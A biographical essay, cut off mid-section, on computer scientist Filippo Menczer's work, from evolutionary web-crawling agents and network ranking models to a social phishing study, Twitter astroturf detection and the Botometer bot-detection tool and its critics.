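# Filippo Menczer: A Professional Biography

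## Training in Rome and San Diego, and the first web agents (1989–2000)

Filippo Menczer is an Italian and American computer scientist who directs the Observatory on Social Media (OSoMe), a research center at Indiana University that studies online manipulation and disinformation. He trained as a physicist in Rome, earned his doctorate at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) in 1998, and taught at the University of Iowa before moving to Indiana. He became a Distinguished Professor in 2020 and Luddy Professor of Informatics and Computer Science in 2021, according to his Indiana University profile, *Filippo Menczer*. In the 1990s he built programs that searched the web by following links. From about 2010 he studied political manipulation on social media, and he later turned to accounts run by AI models. OSoMe's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) lists his contribution to an article in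 *Science* on the danger that coordinated AI accounts pose to democracy.

Both halves of that career concern software that acts with some independence. An agent is a program that chooses its own actions in an environment, such as which link to follow or what to post. A web crawler is a program that downloads web pages by following links, and search engines use crawlers to build their indexes. A social bot is a social media account that software controls at least in part. Menczer's early agents were selective crawlers that read pages on behalf of the person who launched them, without addressing anyone. The accounts he studied later communicate with other people, and the deceptive ones pass for independent human users.

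Menczer was at the Institute of Psychology of Italy's National Research Council in Rome from 1989 to 1991, according to the vita in his dissertation, *Life-like agents* (1998). He was part of a group working on artificial life, which uses software simulations to study lifelike processes such as evolution. His earliest listed publication, from 1989, concerns a high-energy physics experiment; by 1992 he was publishing on the evolution of neural networks. The vita dates his physics degree from La Sapienza, the University of Rome, to 1991, while Indiana University gives 1990.

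He held Fulbright and Rotary Foundation scholarships in 1991–1992, then worked as an instructor at UCSD for two years. He received his master's degree there in 1994, and then held Apple and NATO fellowships until 1996. His doctorate was in both computer science and cognitive science. Richard Belew, a UCSD professor whose research group Menczer had joined, advised him and chaired his committee. The other members included Ted Case, with whom Menczer studied ecological theory, and Jeffrey Elman and John Batali, with whom he studied artificial life. This mix of fields explains much about the thesis, which turns principles from ecology into learning algorithms and applies the algorithms to both biological questions and the web.

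### Local selection and internalization

An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of random candidate solutions to a problem. It scores them, copies the better ones with small random changes, and repeats. To choose which ones to copy, it normally compares candidates with each other. Some versions rank the whole population, while tournament selection takes less computation because each candidate competes with only one or a few others drawn at random. With either method, the population tends to converge on a single good solution. That suits a problem with one best answer, but relevant web pages lie in many places, and a search that converges on one cluster misses the rest.

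Local selection, the first of the dissertation's two main ideas, removes the comparison. Each agent carries a store of energy. Every action uses some, and useful finds add some, provided that no other agent has already used them up. When the store passes a fixed threshold, the agent reproduces and gives half its energy to its offspring. When the store is empty, the agent dies. Agents affect one another only by drawing on the same finite resources, so two agents in distant parts of the environment hardly compete. No central program has to rank the agents, so they can run on separate machines. The drawback is that nothing holds the population at a fixed size, and it can die out.

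Local selection also puts little pressure on agents to improve, because it does not affect an agent whose energy stays between zero and the threshold. Menczer compared it with tournament selection on two classic optimization problems, and it mostly did worse. Tournament selection found shorter routes in a traveling salesman problem with 100 points and satisfied more conditions in a logic puzzle with 100 variables and 430 clauses. Local selection did better only on larger routing problems in which every agent began with a good route. Menczer could not tell whether the selection pressure was too weak or whether he had represented "resources" poorly in these problems.

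The second idea, internalization, is the process by which an agent builds signals from its environment that are associated with success into its own behavior. Menczer's example is the ant, whose habit of following pheromone trails reflects an association between pheromone and food. A software agent can use the change in its energy after each action as such a signal. Learning uses each change immediately to adjust the agent's behavior during its life, while evolution depends on the agent's accumulated energy, which determines whether it reproduces. Learning can therefore pick up regularities that are local or short-lived, and evolution averages out the noise. Menczer also proposed that local selection is necessary for a population to internalize local features. His graph experiments on the question used only local selection, so they support only the weaker claim that it is compatible with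 internalization.

He also used these ideas to model living populations. In Latent Energy Environments (LEE), his ecological simulator, organisms with small neural networks move around a grid and must bring different elements together to release energy, which lets the experimenter set how hard a world is to live in. Populations settled near the size the environment could support, and their growth closely fitted the logistic curve ecologists use for crowded populations. In one experiment, the young learned by imitating their parents, which slowed the evolutionary loss of an otherwise disadvantageous immature stage. The stage eventually disappeared because later generations were born with the behavior their ancestors had needed to learn.

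### Why follow links?

The web gave Menczer a large, changing environment and a practical problem to work on. Search engines answer queries from an index, a record of which words appear on which pages, and an index starts to go out of date as soon as a crawler has collected it. He drew on a survey by Lawrence and Giles, who estimated that the web had more than 320 million pages and found that the best of six popular engines covered about 34% of them. Up to 5% of the links an engine returned were broken. Engines with wider coverage also tended to return more outdated results, with a correlation of −0.7 between coverage and freshness across the six.

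An agent that reads pages live has no stale index, but it can only search well if links lead somewhere useful. Menczer measured this with two quantities. R is the chance that a random link from a relevant page leads to another relevant page. G is the share of all pages that are relevant. The value that links add is then

Θ = R/G − 1

If links carry no information about relevance, R equals G and Θ is zero. If one page in a thousand is relevant, but one in ten links from a relevant page leads to another, Θ is 99. An agent on a relevant page is then a hundred times as likely to reach another by following a random link as by jumping to a random page. For ten test queries, such as "blindness" and "red wine", Menczer found an average Θ of about 9,000 on the search engine Lycos and about 700 on the online *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He called the measurements gross because they treated whatever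 the search engine returned as the set of relevant pages. But even a large error would leave Θ well above zero, and he only needed it to be positive.

### How InfoSpiders searched

InfoSpiders were populations of link-following agents built on local selection and internalization. Menczer presented the first prototype in 1997. A user supplied keywords and a list of starting pages, which could come from a search engine. The program placed an agent on each starting page and gave it an energy of 1, half of what it needed to reproduce.

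Each agent first scored every link on its current page. It carried its own short list of keywords, initially the words of the query, and a small neural network with one input per keyword. For each link, the input was a count of how often the keyword occurred nearby. Closer occurrences counted more, and those more than five links away were ignored. The network combined the inputs into a score, λ, between −1 and 1, which was the agent's estimate of how relevant the linked page would be.

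The agent then picked a link at random, with odds that favored high scores. The probability of choosing link l was

Pr[l] = exp(βλ_l) / Σ exp(βλ)

where the sum runs over all the links on the page. The number β sets how far the agent trusts its own scores. Take a page with two links, scored 0.8 and 0.2. At β = 0 the agent ignores the scores and chooses the better link 50% of the time. At β = 2, the value with which agents started, it does so about 77% of the time, and at β = 5 about 95%. Menczer capped β at 5 so that every agent kept exploring a little.

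Offspring inherited β, so evolution could tune it. In a test on artificial graphs, Menczer varied how accurately the information on a link predicted what it led to, and let populations of agents evolve. The surviving agents had higher values of β where the cues were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.77.

An agent used energy to fetch its chosen page, by default 0.01 for a page that no agent had visited and far less for one already in the shared store of downloaded pages. It gained energy from a new page according to how frequent the query words were on it, about 0.1 if one word in ten was a query word. An agent that kept finding such pages would reach the reproduction threshold of 2 after about a dozen, while an agent that found nothing would run out of energy after 100 pages. A page that another agent had already visited yielded no energy unless the user had rated it. The user could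 mark pages as relevant or irrelevant while the search ran, which changed the energy on those pages and the weight of the words they contained.

The agent then learned by comparing the score it had given the link with a target, which was the page's energy yield plus half the score of the best link leading onward. The onward link counted because a dull page can lead to a good one. If the agent had scored the link at 0.2, the page yielded 0.1, and the best onward link scored 0.6, the target was 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The earlier score was too low by 0.2, so the program adjusted the network's weights to raise such scores in future. This is a form of Q-learning, a standard method for learning the long-run value of actions from rewards.

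Finally, the program checked the agent's energy. The agent died if its energy was zero and produced an offspring if it was at or above the threshold. The offspring took half the parent's energy and a modified copy of its β, network weights and keywords. The copy included the weights the parent had learned during its life, whereas most animals do not inherit what their parents learned. The offspring often also swapped its least useful keyword for a word that was common on the page where it was created, and it could take some keywords from another agent on the same page.

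Menczer followed individual agents through one search of the encyclopedia, on organized social services, to see what effect this had. One agent, born on a page where "house", "hull" and "Addams" were prominent, had replaced the keywords "private" and "alleviate" with "Addams" and "hull", which refer to the reformer Jane Addams and Hull House. A contemporary born on a page about workhouses and the poor had the same keywords, except that "Addams" was replaced by "th", the ending of ordinal numbers such as those that name centuries, which was common on that page. Two other agents started from the same page but took different paths. By the end, one gave the word "public" a weight of 0.75, treating it as a strong sign of relevance, while the other gave it a weight of −0.42, counting it against a link. These few agents, chosen as illustrations, show the mechanism working but not how much it contributed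 to the system's success.

### The tests

In *Adaptive Retrieval Agents* (2000), Menczer and Belew evaluated the approach on artificial graphs, on a controlled part of the web and, in a preliminary way, on the full web. The dissertation describes the graph and encyclopedia experiments in detail.

The artificial graphs had 1,000 nodes each, with an average of five links per node. Menczer could set how many nodes were relevant, how strongly they linked to one another and how many separate clusters they formed. He ran local and tournament selection on 64 combinations of these settings and stopped each run when the agents had visited half the nodes. Local selection found more of the relevant nodes throughout, generally two to ten times as many. Its advantage grew with the number of clusters, as one would expect if tournament populations were crowding into a single cluster. When relevant nodes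 linked to each other no more often than chance (Θ = 0), local selection did only slightly better than a random walk.

For the controlled part of the web, Menczer used 19,427 pages from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, roughly a tenth of the encyclopedia. Nobody knows the full set of relevant pages for an ordinary web query, but Britannica's editors had filed every article under a tree of topics. A topic's title could serve as the query, and the articles filed under it as the correct answers. Menczer hid the matching branch of the tree from the agents so that they could not read the answers from it. According to Indiana University's *Web IR, topical crawlers, and InfoSpiders*, the collection later appeared on the CD-ROM of Belew's book *Finding Out About*, which has a chapter discussing InfoSpiders.

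The simplest method compared with InfoSpiders was breadth-first search, which visits every page one link away, then every page two links away, and so on. In the best case, InfoSpiders needed only a tenth as many page visits. But the comparison favored InfoSpiders, because they could also search the articles and stopped at the first relevant page of any kind, while breadth-first search had to find the exact page for the query within the topic tree.

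Best-first search was harder to beat. It keeps a single queue of the links found so far and always follows the one with the highest score, and Menczer gave it the same scoring method as InfoSpiders. A query counted as complete if the search found a tenth of the relevant articles within 10,000 new pages. InfoSpiders completed more queries except at the deepest level of the topic tree, farthest from the starting page, where best-first search did better by 1%. On the queries that each method completed, InfoSpiders were significantly faster at the shallower levels, while best-first search was faster at very deep ones.

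Two features of the setup bear on that result. Menczer limited the best-first queue to the initial size of the InfoSpiders population, by default 21 links, so best-first search discarded most of the links it found. He also measured time differently for the two methods. For best-first search, he counted every new page fetched. For InfoSpiders, he assumed that the agents would run in parallel on many machines and counted only the longest chain of visits by any one line of descent. This is a fair measure of how long a user would wait, and it even counted repeat visits against the agents, but it does not show whether InfoSpiders fetched fewer pages in total. The speed advantage applies to a distributed system that Menczer had simulated but not yet built.

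Simulated user ratings improved the results further, especially for queries the agents would otherwise have failed to complete. The program generated these ratings from the editors' classification every 50 new pages, so they were more regular and accurate than a real user's would be.

Menczer noted that the encyclopedia was also better structured than the web, with relevant pages more likely to link to one another. Professional editors had written and sorted all its documents. He was less worried about the weakness on deep queries, because he expected users to begin with a search engine, which would start the agents close to relevant pages. He presented InfoSpiders throughout as a complement to search engines.

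Live agents also used more network capacity per query than search engines, because an engine's crawl serves many queries while an agent's page visits serve a single user. Menczer proposed that engines update their indexes half as often and leave the saved capacity to the agents. This would free enough capacity for 100 live page visits per query if an engine was fetching about 200 pages for every query it answered. He estimated that AltaVista, then a leading engine, fetched about 5, and that this figure would reach 200 in about five years if the web doubled in size each year. The calculation assumed that the number of queries stayed constant. If queries grew as fast as the web, the figure would stay at 5 and the agents would never get the capacity they needed.

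## From Iowa to Indiana: web search and network science (1998–2010)

Menczer was an assistant professor in the University of Iowa's Department of Management Sciences from 1998 to 2003, according to Indiana University. He continued to work there on InfoSpiders, which in his dissertation were a personal service that ran alongside a search engine. He now proposed building them into search engines, and in 2002 the US National Science Foundation gave him a CAREER award, a grant for early-career researchers, to pursue the idea until 2007.

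Search engines crawled the web before taking queries, so their users' interests did not influence which pages they collected. In *Scalable Search Engines Via Adaptive Topic-Driven Crawlers*, Menczer argued that since no engine could cover the whole web, engines should use queries to help choose what to crawl. His project summary, *CAREER*, lists several ways to do this. Adaptive crawlers could replace an engine's ordinary ones, run extra searches for particular queries, or build indexes for engines devoted to one subject. Adding the results to a shared index would also spread the load of a live search over many users. That load was the main economic problem with the original InfoSpiders.

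### Topical crawlers

A topical crawler downloads web pages on one subject by predicting which links lead to relevant pages. InfoSpiders did this with learning and evolution, but other topical crawlers followed fixed rules. In *Topical web crawlers*, Menczer, Pant and Srinivasan (2004) compared how well the two approaches worked with the same resources. They did the work at Iowa, but Menczer had moved to Indiana by the time it was published.

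They took 50 topics from the Open Directory Project, a web directory maintained by volunteers. The crawlers received only the topic's category names, as a short query. The targets were the pages that the volunteers had listed under the topic. To judge the relevance of the other pages the crawlers found, they used the volunteers' descriptions of the targets, which were not given to the crawlers. Each crawl began from ten pages chosen by tracing links three steps back from the targets.

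If each page has about ten links, about 1,000 three-link paths lead from each starting page, or 10,000 from all the starting pages combined. A crawler that followed links blindly and visited 1,000 pages could therefore expect to find at most about 10% of the targets.

To make the comparison fairer than the one in the dissertation, Menczer and colleagues gave every crawler the same page limit and the same small memory, which they varied from 256 to 2,048 links. They also recorded each crawler's processor time.

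A crawler has to balance exploitation (following the links that look best) against exploration (trying others in case its scores are wrong). A new combination of the two gave the best results. The evolutionary crawler overtook the best non-adaptive one only after long enough crawls, presumably because its agents needed experience to improve their estimates. It also performed best relative to the computation it used, since its agents could share the work. The evolutionary crawler therefore suits a search engine building an index better than a user waiting for an answer. The comparison covered only this difficult task, so it does not show how the crawlers would rank when they start from pages already known to be relevant.

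### The physicists at Indiana

Menczer moved to Indiana University in 2003 as an associate professor of informatics and computer science. Alessandro Vespignani, a physicist who had also studied at La Sapienza in Rome, arrived the next year, according to Northeastern University's *Alessandro Vespignani*. Vespignani studied how diseases and other things spread through networks. Santo Fortunato, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics from Bielefeld, was a postdoctoral researcher in his group from 2005 to 2007 and returned to Indiana as a professor in 2016, according to Indiana University's *Santo Fortunato*.

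Alessandro Flammini, who later worked with Menczer on social bots, had a doctorate in condensed-matter physics from Trieste. He had held research posts at Cambridge, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Lausanne, according to Indiana University's *Alessandro Flammini*. His background was in statistical mechanics, which explains the behavior of a large system through the interactions of its parts. He and his colleagues applied that approach to the web. They treated pages as nodes in a network and asked how millions of separate decisions to link or click produce a few very popular sites. Menczer's CAREER grant helped pay for two studies of this question in 2006.

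### Network growth by ranking

A node's degree is the number of links it has. In a scale-free network, most nodes have few links and a small number have very many. More exactly, for large k, the share of nodes with k links is proportional to k^(−γ), where γ is a fixed exponent. The most popular explanation in 2006 was preferential attachment, in which a new node links to an existing one with a probability proportional to that node's degree. This gives γ = 3, but the explanation works only if the proportionality is exact. It also assumes that the people who create links are guided by how many links each page already has.

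Fortunato, Flammini and Menczer, in *Scale-free network growth by ranking*, needed less information. People often cannot say how popular two things are, but they can say which is more popular. In the model, every node has a rank R according to some measure of prestige, with R = 1 at the top. The probability that a new node links to the node of rank R is

Pr[R] = R^(−α) / Σ j^(−α)

where the sum runs over the ranks j of all existing nodes, and α sets how strongly new links favor the top.

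Suppose first that the oldest node ranks highest, so that ranks never change. The node at rank R then ends up with a number of links, k, proportional to R^(−α). Conversely, R is proportional to k^(−1/α). Since R is also the number of nodes with at least as many links, the number of nodes with at least k links falls as k^(−1/α). The number with exactly k links falls one power faster, so

γ = 1 + 1/α

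With α = 1, the second-ranked node is half as likely as the first to receive a new link, and the tenth is a tenth as likely. The exponent γ is 2, so nodes with at least 1,000 links are a tenth as common as nodes with at least 100. With α = 0.5, top-ranked nodes have a smaller advantage: the fourth node is half as likely as the first to receive a new link, and the hundredth is a tenth as likely. The exponent γ is then 3, as in preferential attachment, and nodes with at least 1,000 links are a hundredth as common as those with at least 100.

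In simulations with up to a million nodes, the same formula held when nodes were ranked by degree, and even when they were ranked by an arbitrary score unrelated to links. A network can therefore develop a few hugely popular nodes whatever the ranking is based on, so their popularity alone is not evidence of quality.

The web was a good test because search engines show people ranked lists. Search engine logs indicated that the chance of a click fell with rank with an exponent of α = 1.6. The formula then gives γ of about 1.6, while the measured value was about 2.1. If γ were below 2, a few pages would capture a fixed share of all links however large the web grew.

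The difference arises because no query returns the whole web. When Fortunato and colleagues let each new node see only a subset of the others, varying in size as real search results do, the predicted exponent became 2.1. They had measured how people click and how long result lists are separately, without adjusting either to fit the web's links, so the match is some evidence for the model. But the calculation assumes that people know only the pages search engines show them, and link to those pages.

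### Did search engines favor popular sites?

Short result lists also mattered in the second study, which tested a common fear about search engines. Engines put heavily linked pages near the top of their results, people find those pages and link to them, and the new links push them higher still. Critics called this the entrenchment effect, or "Googlearchy". Pandey, Roy, Olston and colleagues (2005), in *Shuffling a Stacked Deck*, warned that it shut out high-quality new pages.

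In *The egalitarian effect of search engines*, Fortunato, Menczer and colleagues (2006) first worked out what the fear implied. If people only followed links, a page with ten times as many links would get about ten times the traffic. If people only used search engines, and every query ranked the entire web by links, the team estimated that traffic would grow as the number of links to the power 1.8, so the same page would get about 60 times the traffic.

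They compared these predictions with data on 28,164 websites, most chosen at random and about 2,000 chosen from among the busiest. Yahoo supplied the number of links to each site. Alexa, which recorded the browsing of people who had installed its toolbar, supplied three months of traffic data. Traffic grew more slowly than the number of links, so a site with ten times the links got less than ten times the visits. Both models had overestimated the advantage of popular sites. Vespignani and Flammini were the other two authors, and the four wrote that the result contradicted their intuition.

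They attributed it to the difference between a page's rank on the whole web and its rank in the results of a single query. In a list of a million pages, the last would receive about six billion times fewer clicks than the first. If a query returns only 20 pages, with those same two first and last, the gap shrinks to a factor of about 130. A little-known page on a narrow subject may even come first. The group simulated 4.5 million queries, using the range of result-list sizes from real AltaVista searches, and the simulated traffic closely followed the measured traffic.

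The traffic data support a weaker claim than the paper's title. Alexa counted visits regardless of how people arrived, but the paper's discussion treats the figures as traffic from search engines. The data show that visits were less concentrated than links. The argument that search engines caused this depends on the simulation, which assumes that popular pages are no more likely than others to match a query. If popular pages match more queries, the equalizing effect would be smaller.

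A later analysis of web-tracking data, *You are how (and where) you search?*, found that the top five results drew around 90% of clicks, and suggested that this can contribute to a rich-get-richer effect. The 2006 model already includes a strong preference for the top results, so the finding does not refute it. The effect depends on whether different queries put different sites at the top.

### Social phishing

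In April 2005, Menczer and Markus Jakobsson, a security researcher at Indiana, measured how much using a friend's name increases the success of phishing, a fraud in which the attacker poses as someone trustworthy to obtain private information. The graduate students Tom Jagatic and Nathaniel Johnson coauthored the study, which began as a student project.

The researchers sent students at their own university deceptive messages asking them to enter their university password on an outside website. Some messages appeared to come from a friend, others from a stranger with a university address. *Social Phishing* (2007) reports that 16% of the students complied when the apparent sender was a stranger and 72% when it was a friend. The blogger Hoffman (2007) gives the counts as 15 of 94 students and 349 of 487. Among science students, none of the 17 in the stranger group complied, but 77 of the 96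 in the friend group did.

The team had chosen students who disclosed a lot about themselves online, so 72% is not an estimate for students in general. The rate for messages from strangers may also be high, because a university address invites some trust. These factors don't explain the gap between the groups as easily. Students deceived by a friend's name overlooked several warning signs, including a web address that clearly did not belong to the university.

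A university human subjects committee had approved the experiment, and the researchers stored no passwords. The students learned of it afterwards from a message that also invited them to comment on a blog. Most of the 440 posts over the next three days were supportive. Of the 1,731 people involved, including those the researchers had impersonated, 30 complained to the campus support center and seven asked to be left out of the results.

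Some critics nevertheless called the study unethical or illegal and wanted the researchers fired, expelled or prosecuted. Many believed that someone had broken into their email accounts. Others understood that the researchers had found their friends through public social network pages, and called that an invasion of privacy. Nobody who posted admitted to being fooled. The student newspaper put the dispute on its front page twice in three days, according to CNetS's *Social Phishing*.

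The researchers took the anger as a sign of the psychological harm that phishing does to its victims. That does not answer the students' objection, since the researchers had caused the harm themselves. They did concede that some people whose names they had used feared a computer virus, and that the timing, near the end of the semester, may have added to the stress. Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz wrote in *Designing Ethical Phishing Experiments* that an ethical experiment must not expose participants to risk, but that the precautions can change how people perceive the message, so the measured success rate may differ from that of a real attack.

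### A center for network research

From 2009 to 2011, Menczer chaired a division of Indiana's School of Informatics and Computing and was associate director of the Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research (CNetS), which Vespignani had founded. Vespignani left the university in 2011, and Menczer, by then a full professor, directed the center until 2015.

By 2010 the group had reason to distrust popularity and friends' names, two signals that people rely on online. Popularity can come from a ranking unrelated to quality, and people may ignore obvious warnings when they see a friend's name. Social media posts combine both signals, because they appear under familiar names and show how many people have shared them.

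## Political manipulation on Twitter and the founding of the Observatory (2010–2019)

In 2010 Menczer's group began studying how political campaigns fake popularity on Twitter. Before a special Senate election in Massachusetts, nine fake accounts had sent 929 tweets in 138 minutes, all linking to a website that smeared the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley. Real users passed the link on, and Google soon placed it at the top of its results for her name.

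Astroturfing means disguising an organized campaign as a spontaneous grassroots movement. *Detecting and Tracking the Spread of Astroturf Memes in Microblog Streams* (Ratkiewicz, Conover, Menczer, Flammini and colleagues, 2010) presented Truthy, a system for detecting astroturfing during that year's US midterm elections. The name came from the comedian Stephen Colbert's term for things that people claim to know from emotion rather than evidence.

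Twitter gave the group a sample of public tweets, which grew from about four million a day to eight million. Truthy searched the sample for about 2,500 keywords, including the names of all candidates for federal office and hashtags popular with conservatives and liberals. It then grouped the matching tweets into memes, sets of tweets that shared a hashtag, a username, a web address or a phrase. It stored a meme's tweets only while the meme was appearing at least five times an hour. Of the 305 million tweets it collected between September 14 and October 27, 1.2 million contained a keyword and 600,000 also met the frequency threshold.

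For each meme, Truthy drew a network of accounts. If Bob retweeted Alice, or Alice mentioned Bob, it drew an arrow from Alice to Bob, and each further contact gave the arrow more weight. The team expected a real news story to enter the network through many unconnected users, while a faked one might depend on a few accounts that repeatedly retweeted each other. The average arrow weight did turn out to be the most useful clue. Truthy could therefore look for deception without judging whether a message was true.

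Human reviewers labeled 366 memes, 61 as truthy and 305 as legitimate, to train and test a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to sort new ones. It correctly identified 45 of the 61 truthy memes and wrongly flagged 11 of the 305 legitimate ones. Its accuracy was 93%, but labeling every meme legitimate would have been 83% accurate. Accuracy rose to 96% when the team balanced the two groups by repeating truthy examples, but this figure is less informative because copies of the same meme could appear in both the training and the test data.

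One account, @PeaceKaren_25, posted over 10,000 tweets in four months, nearly all in support of Republican candidates. A second account retweeted every one of them and wrote nothing of its own. In Delaware, about ten bots sent thousands of tweets in a smear campaign against Chris Coons, the Democratic candidate for the Senate. The bots varied the hashtags and added junk characters to web addresses so that Twitter would not notice the duplicates. They also mentioned the same popular users, so that these users would seem to hear the news from several people. Twitter suspended many of the accounts after the press reported on them.

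### Retweets and mentions

In *Political Polarization on Twitter* (2011), Conover, Ratkiewicz and colleagues used the same stream of tweets to study who communicated with whom before the election. They started with two popular hashtags, #p2 for progressives and #tcot for conservatives, and added others that often appeared alongside them. This gave them about 252,000 tweets from more than 45,000 users.

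They built one network from retweets and another from mentions, which included replies. An algorithm split each network into two groups using only the links between users. Two of the researchers then read the tweets of 1,000 users and classified each user as left-leaning, right-leaning or undecidable. In the retweet network, one group was 93% right-leaning and the other 80% left-leaning. In the mention network, more than 97% of users fell into a single group, which was 52% right-leaning and 40% left-leaning.

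Retweets between left and right occurred at only 3–5% of the rate expected if users ignored politics, while mentions occurred at 68–77%. Menczer and his coauthors suggested that partisans provoked these mentions by adding the other side's hashtags to their own tweets. For example, a conservative who adds #p2 to a tweet puts it in front of progressives, who are unlikely to retweet it but may reply. Users who mixed hashtags from both sides did exchange more mentions with their opponents, which fits the explanation but does not prove it, since people who enjoy arguing may do both.

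Conover and colleagues did not take the mentions as a sign of healthy debate. Many tweets were more extreme than what people say face to face, and they often disparaged the other side, so the exchanges might have deepened the divide. The sample consisted of people who used political hashtags, so the results may not hold for those who follow politics less closely.

### The dispute over federal funding

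In July 2011 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded a grant for research on how memes spread. The recipients were Menczer, Flammini, Vespignani and their Indiana colleague Johan Bollen, according to BioSpace's *National Science Foundation Awards Indiana University's Truthy Team $905,000 to Develop Tools*. The project became a political issue in August 2014, when the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative website, reported that the government was creating a database to track "hate speech" on Twitter. Fox News then took up the story, and on October 17 Ajit Pai, a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, criticized the project in the Washington Post.

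Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, then opened an investigation. In November he asked the NSF for all its records on the grant, which he said was worth $919,917. In a statement published by the House Science Committee (2014), he accused the team of proposing "standards for online political speech" and of building a website that "targeted conservative political comments". He also suggested that Truthy had led social media companies to silence people by closing their accounts.

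Menczer and Flammini replied in an interview with the Monkey Cage, a Washington Post blog (the text is now hosted by Good Authority). They said they analyzed public tweets in bulk and did not monitor individuals, and they agreed with Pai that the government should not decide what counts as misinformation. *The Truth about Truthy* (2014), a response from their Center for Complex Networks and Systems Research, added that the algorithms did not take a message's politics into account and that the project had never been a way to terminate accounts. Five computing societies defended the research in a joint letter to Congress that appears in the Computing Research Association's *Computing Community Weighs in on “Truthy” Controversy* (2014).

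Some of the critics' claims had a factual basis. The grant's own description said that the service could "detect hate speech", as the Heritage Foundation's *Congress Must Stop Yet Another Attempt to Muffle Free Speech* pointed out. Most of the suspicious accounts that the team described in 2010 supported Republicans, and Twitter suspended some of them. But Truthy's keywords covered both parties, Twitter itself decided which accounts to suspend, and the election work came before the grant. The classifier relied mainly on the shape of each network. People had labeled its training examples, which could have introduced some bias, but nothing in the published method singled out conservatives. Lucibella reported in *APS News*, a newsletter for physicists, that the grant was one of about 60 NSF grants that the committee questioned.

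### How Botometer scores an account

The Truthy website's demonstrations included BotOrNot, a public tool for judging whether a Twitter account was automated. The group released it in May 2014 and later renamed it Botometer. Two months after the release, *The Rise of Social Bots* (Ferrara, Varol and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the harm bots could do and ways to detect them. Emilio Ferrara, the lead author, was then at Indiana and later moved to the University of Southern California, where he continued to work with the group.

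*BotOrNot* (Davis, Varol and colleagues, 2016) explained how the tool worked. The tool downloaded up to 200 of an account's latest tweets and up to 100 recent tweets that mentioned the account, then used them to calculate more than 1,000 features. These fell into six classes: the account's profile, its contacts, its retweet and mention networks, the timing of its posts, its language and the emotions it expressed.

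The features then went into a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the account is less than a year old, and then classifies the account as a bot or a human. The tests came from training on about 15,000 bots, which other researchers had caught using decoy accounts, and 16,000 humans. The score, from 0 to 1, is roughly the share of trees that classify the account as a bot. Six more forests, one for each class of features, showed users which aspects of the account looked automated.

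In tests, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen human 95% of the time. Davis and colleagues warned that this probably overstated the tool's current performance, because the training examples were old. A score of 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance that the account is a bot, since that chance depends on how common bots are.

Onur Varol, who worked on the tool as a doctoral student at Indiana, led an attempt to find out how common bots were. He completed his doctorate in 2017, did postdoctoral research at Northeastern University and later joined the faculty of Sabancı University in Istanbul. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (2017), Varol, Ferrara and colleagues scored about 14 million English-language accounts that had posted at least 90 times in three months. They also labeled 3,000 accounts by hand, chosen evenly across the range of scores, to test the tool on newer bots.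 On these accounts, the tool ranked a bot above a human only 85% of the time.

They estimated that 9–15% of active accounts were bots, depending on the training data. A model trained only on the older bots gave 9%, and models trained only on the newer, hand-labeled accounts gave up to 15%. Twitter's own 2014 estimate was 5–8.5% of its users.

The group produced both figures by counting the accounts that scored above a threshold, which it set where the model classified accounts most accurately. When the team weighted the original model's results to match the 14 million accounts, the model agreed with the human labels 86% of the time. The 14% disagreement is about as large as the share of bots the team was trying to measure. Some of the errors cancel out, because the model both misses bots and labels people as bots, but the count does not correct for any imbalance between the two. The human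 labels were also uncertain, since pairs of annotators agreed on only 75% of accounts.

### How many flagged accounts are people?

Even an accurate test can flag as many people as bots if bots are rare. If 1,000 of 10,000 accounts are bots, a test that is right 90% of the time for both bots and people would flag 900 of the bots and 900 of the 9,000 people. A researcher who counted the flags would conclude that 18% of the accounts were bots, when the true figure is 10%. If none of the accounts were bots, the test would still flag 1,000 of them.

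Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science*, measured this effect in Botometer. They collected daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. The humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and many of the bots openly identified themselves as bots. These accounts should have been easy to classify. Botometer separated the American politicians from the bots well, but did much worse with the German politicians.

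They then adjusted the mix to contain 15% bots, the upper estimate from the 2017 study, and applied a strict threshold of 0.76 that an earlier study had used. The test missed about 80% of the bots, and 41% of the accounts above the threshold were human. In the comparison with German politicians, 76% of the flagged accounts were human. About 27% of the newly collected bots scored above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a study's results could depend on the day researchers collected the data.

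In *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, Gallwitz and Kreil (2022) inspected hundreds of accounts that peer-reviewed studies had counted as social bots and did not find a single real bot. They concluded that studies using Botometer to measure the number or influence of social bots had examined only Botometer's errors.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions. Gallwitz and Kreil define social bots as automated accounts that malicious actors use to manipulate public opinion. The Indiana group also includes harmless automation, so it considers Botometer correct when it flags an account that automatically posts news headlines, while its critics consider that a mistake. But the broader definition does not explain why Botometer flagged German politicians, and a study of political manipulation needs the narrower one.

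Botometer's makers replied to Rauchfleisch and Kaiser that some of the politicians' accounts might be partly automated. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked the 27 politicians whom Botometer had flagged and found only one plausible case, a politician whose Facebook posts also appeared automatically on Twitter. Most of the others had hardly been active. Botometer's makers also released a fourth version. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser accepted that it was better overall but thought it still had problems with other languages and with changes over time.

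The tool's website sensibly advised users against treating every account above an arbitrary score as a bot, but the group's own studies had used thresholds to count bots. Menczer returned to the dispute in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (2025), written with Stefano Cresci and others. They acknowledged that bias and exaggerated results had damaged the field, and rejected what they considered fallacious arguments by both its supporters and its opponents. Better methods and clearer definitions would help future studies but would not validate earlier bot counts.

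### Bots and low-credibility news

These errors matter for the group's best-known claim about bots, which concerned the 2016 US presidential election. *The spread of low-credibility content by social bots* (Shao, Ciampaglia and colleagues, 2018) combined Botometer with Hoaxy, an open platform from Indiana that tracks how links to dubious stories and fact-checks spread on Twitter. The group counted a website as a low-credibility source if news or fact-checking organizations had identified it as routinely publishing dubious stories. They followed 120 of these sites from May 2016 to March 2017 and collected nearly 390,000 articles and all 13.6 million public tweets that linked to them.

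Judging sources was more practical than checking every article. The team read a random sample of articles and could verify fewer than 15% of them, which supports judging by source instead. The list of sources included satirical sites such as The Onion, but removing The Onion did not change the results for the most viral stories.

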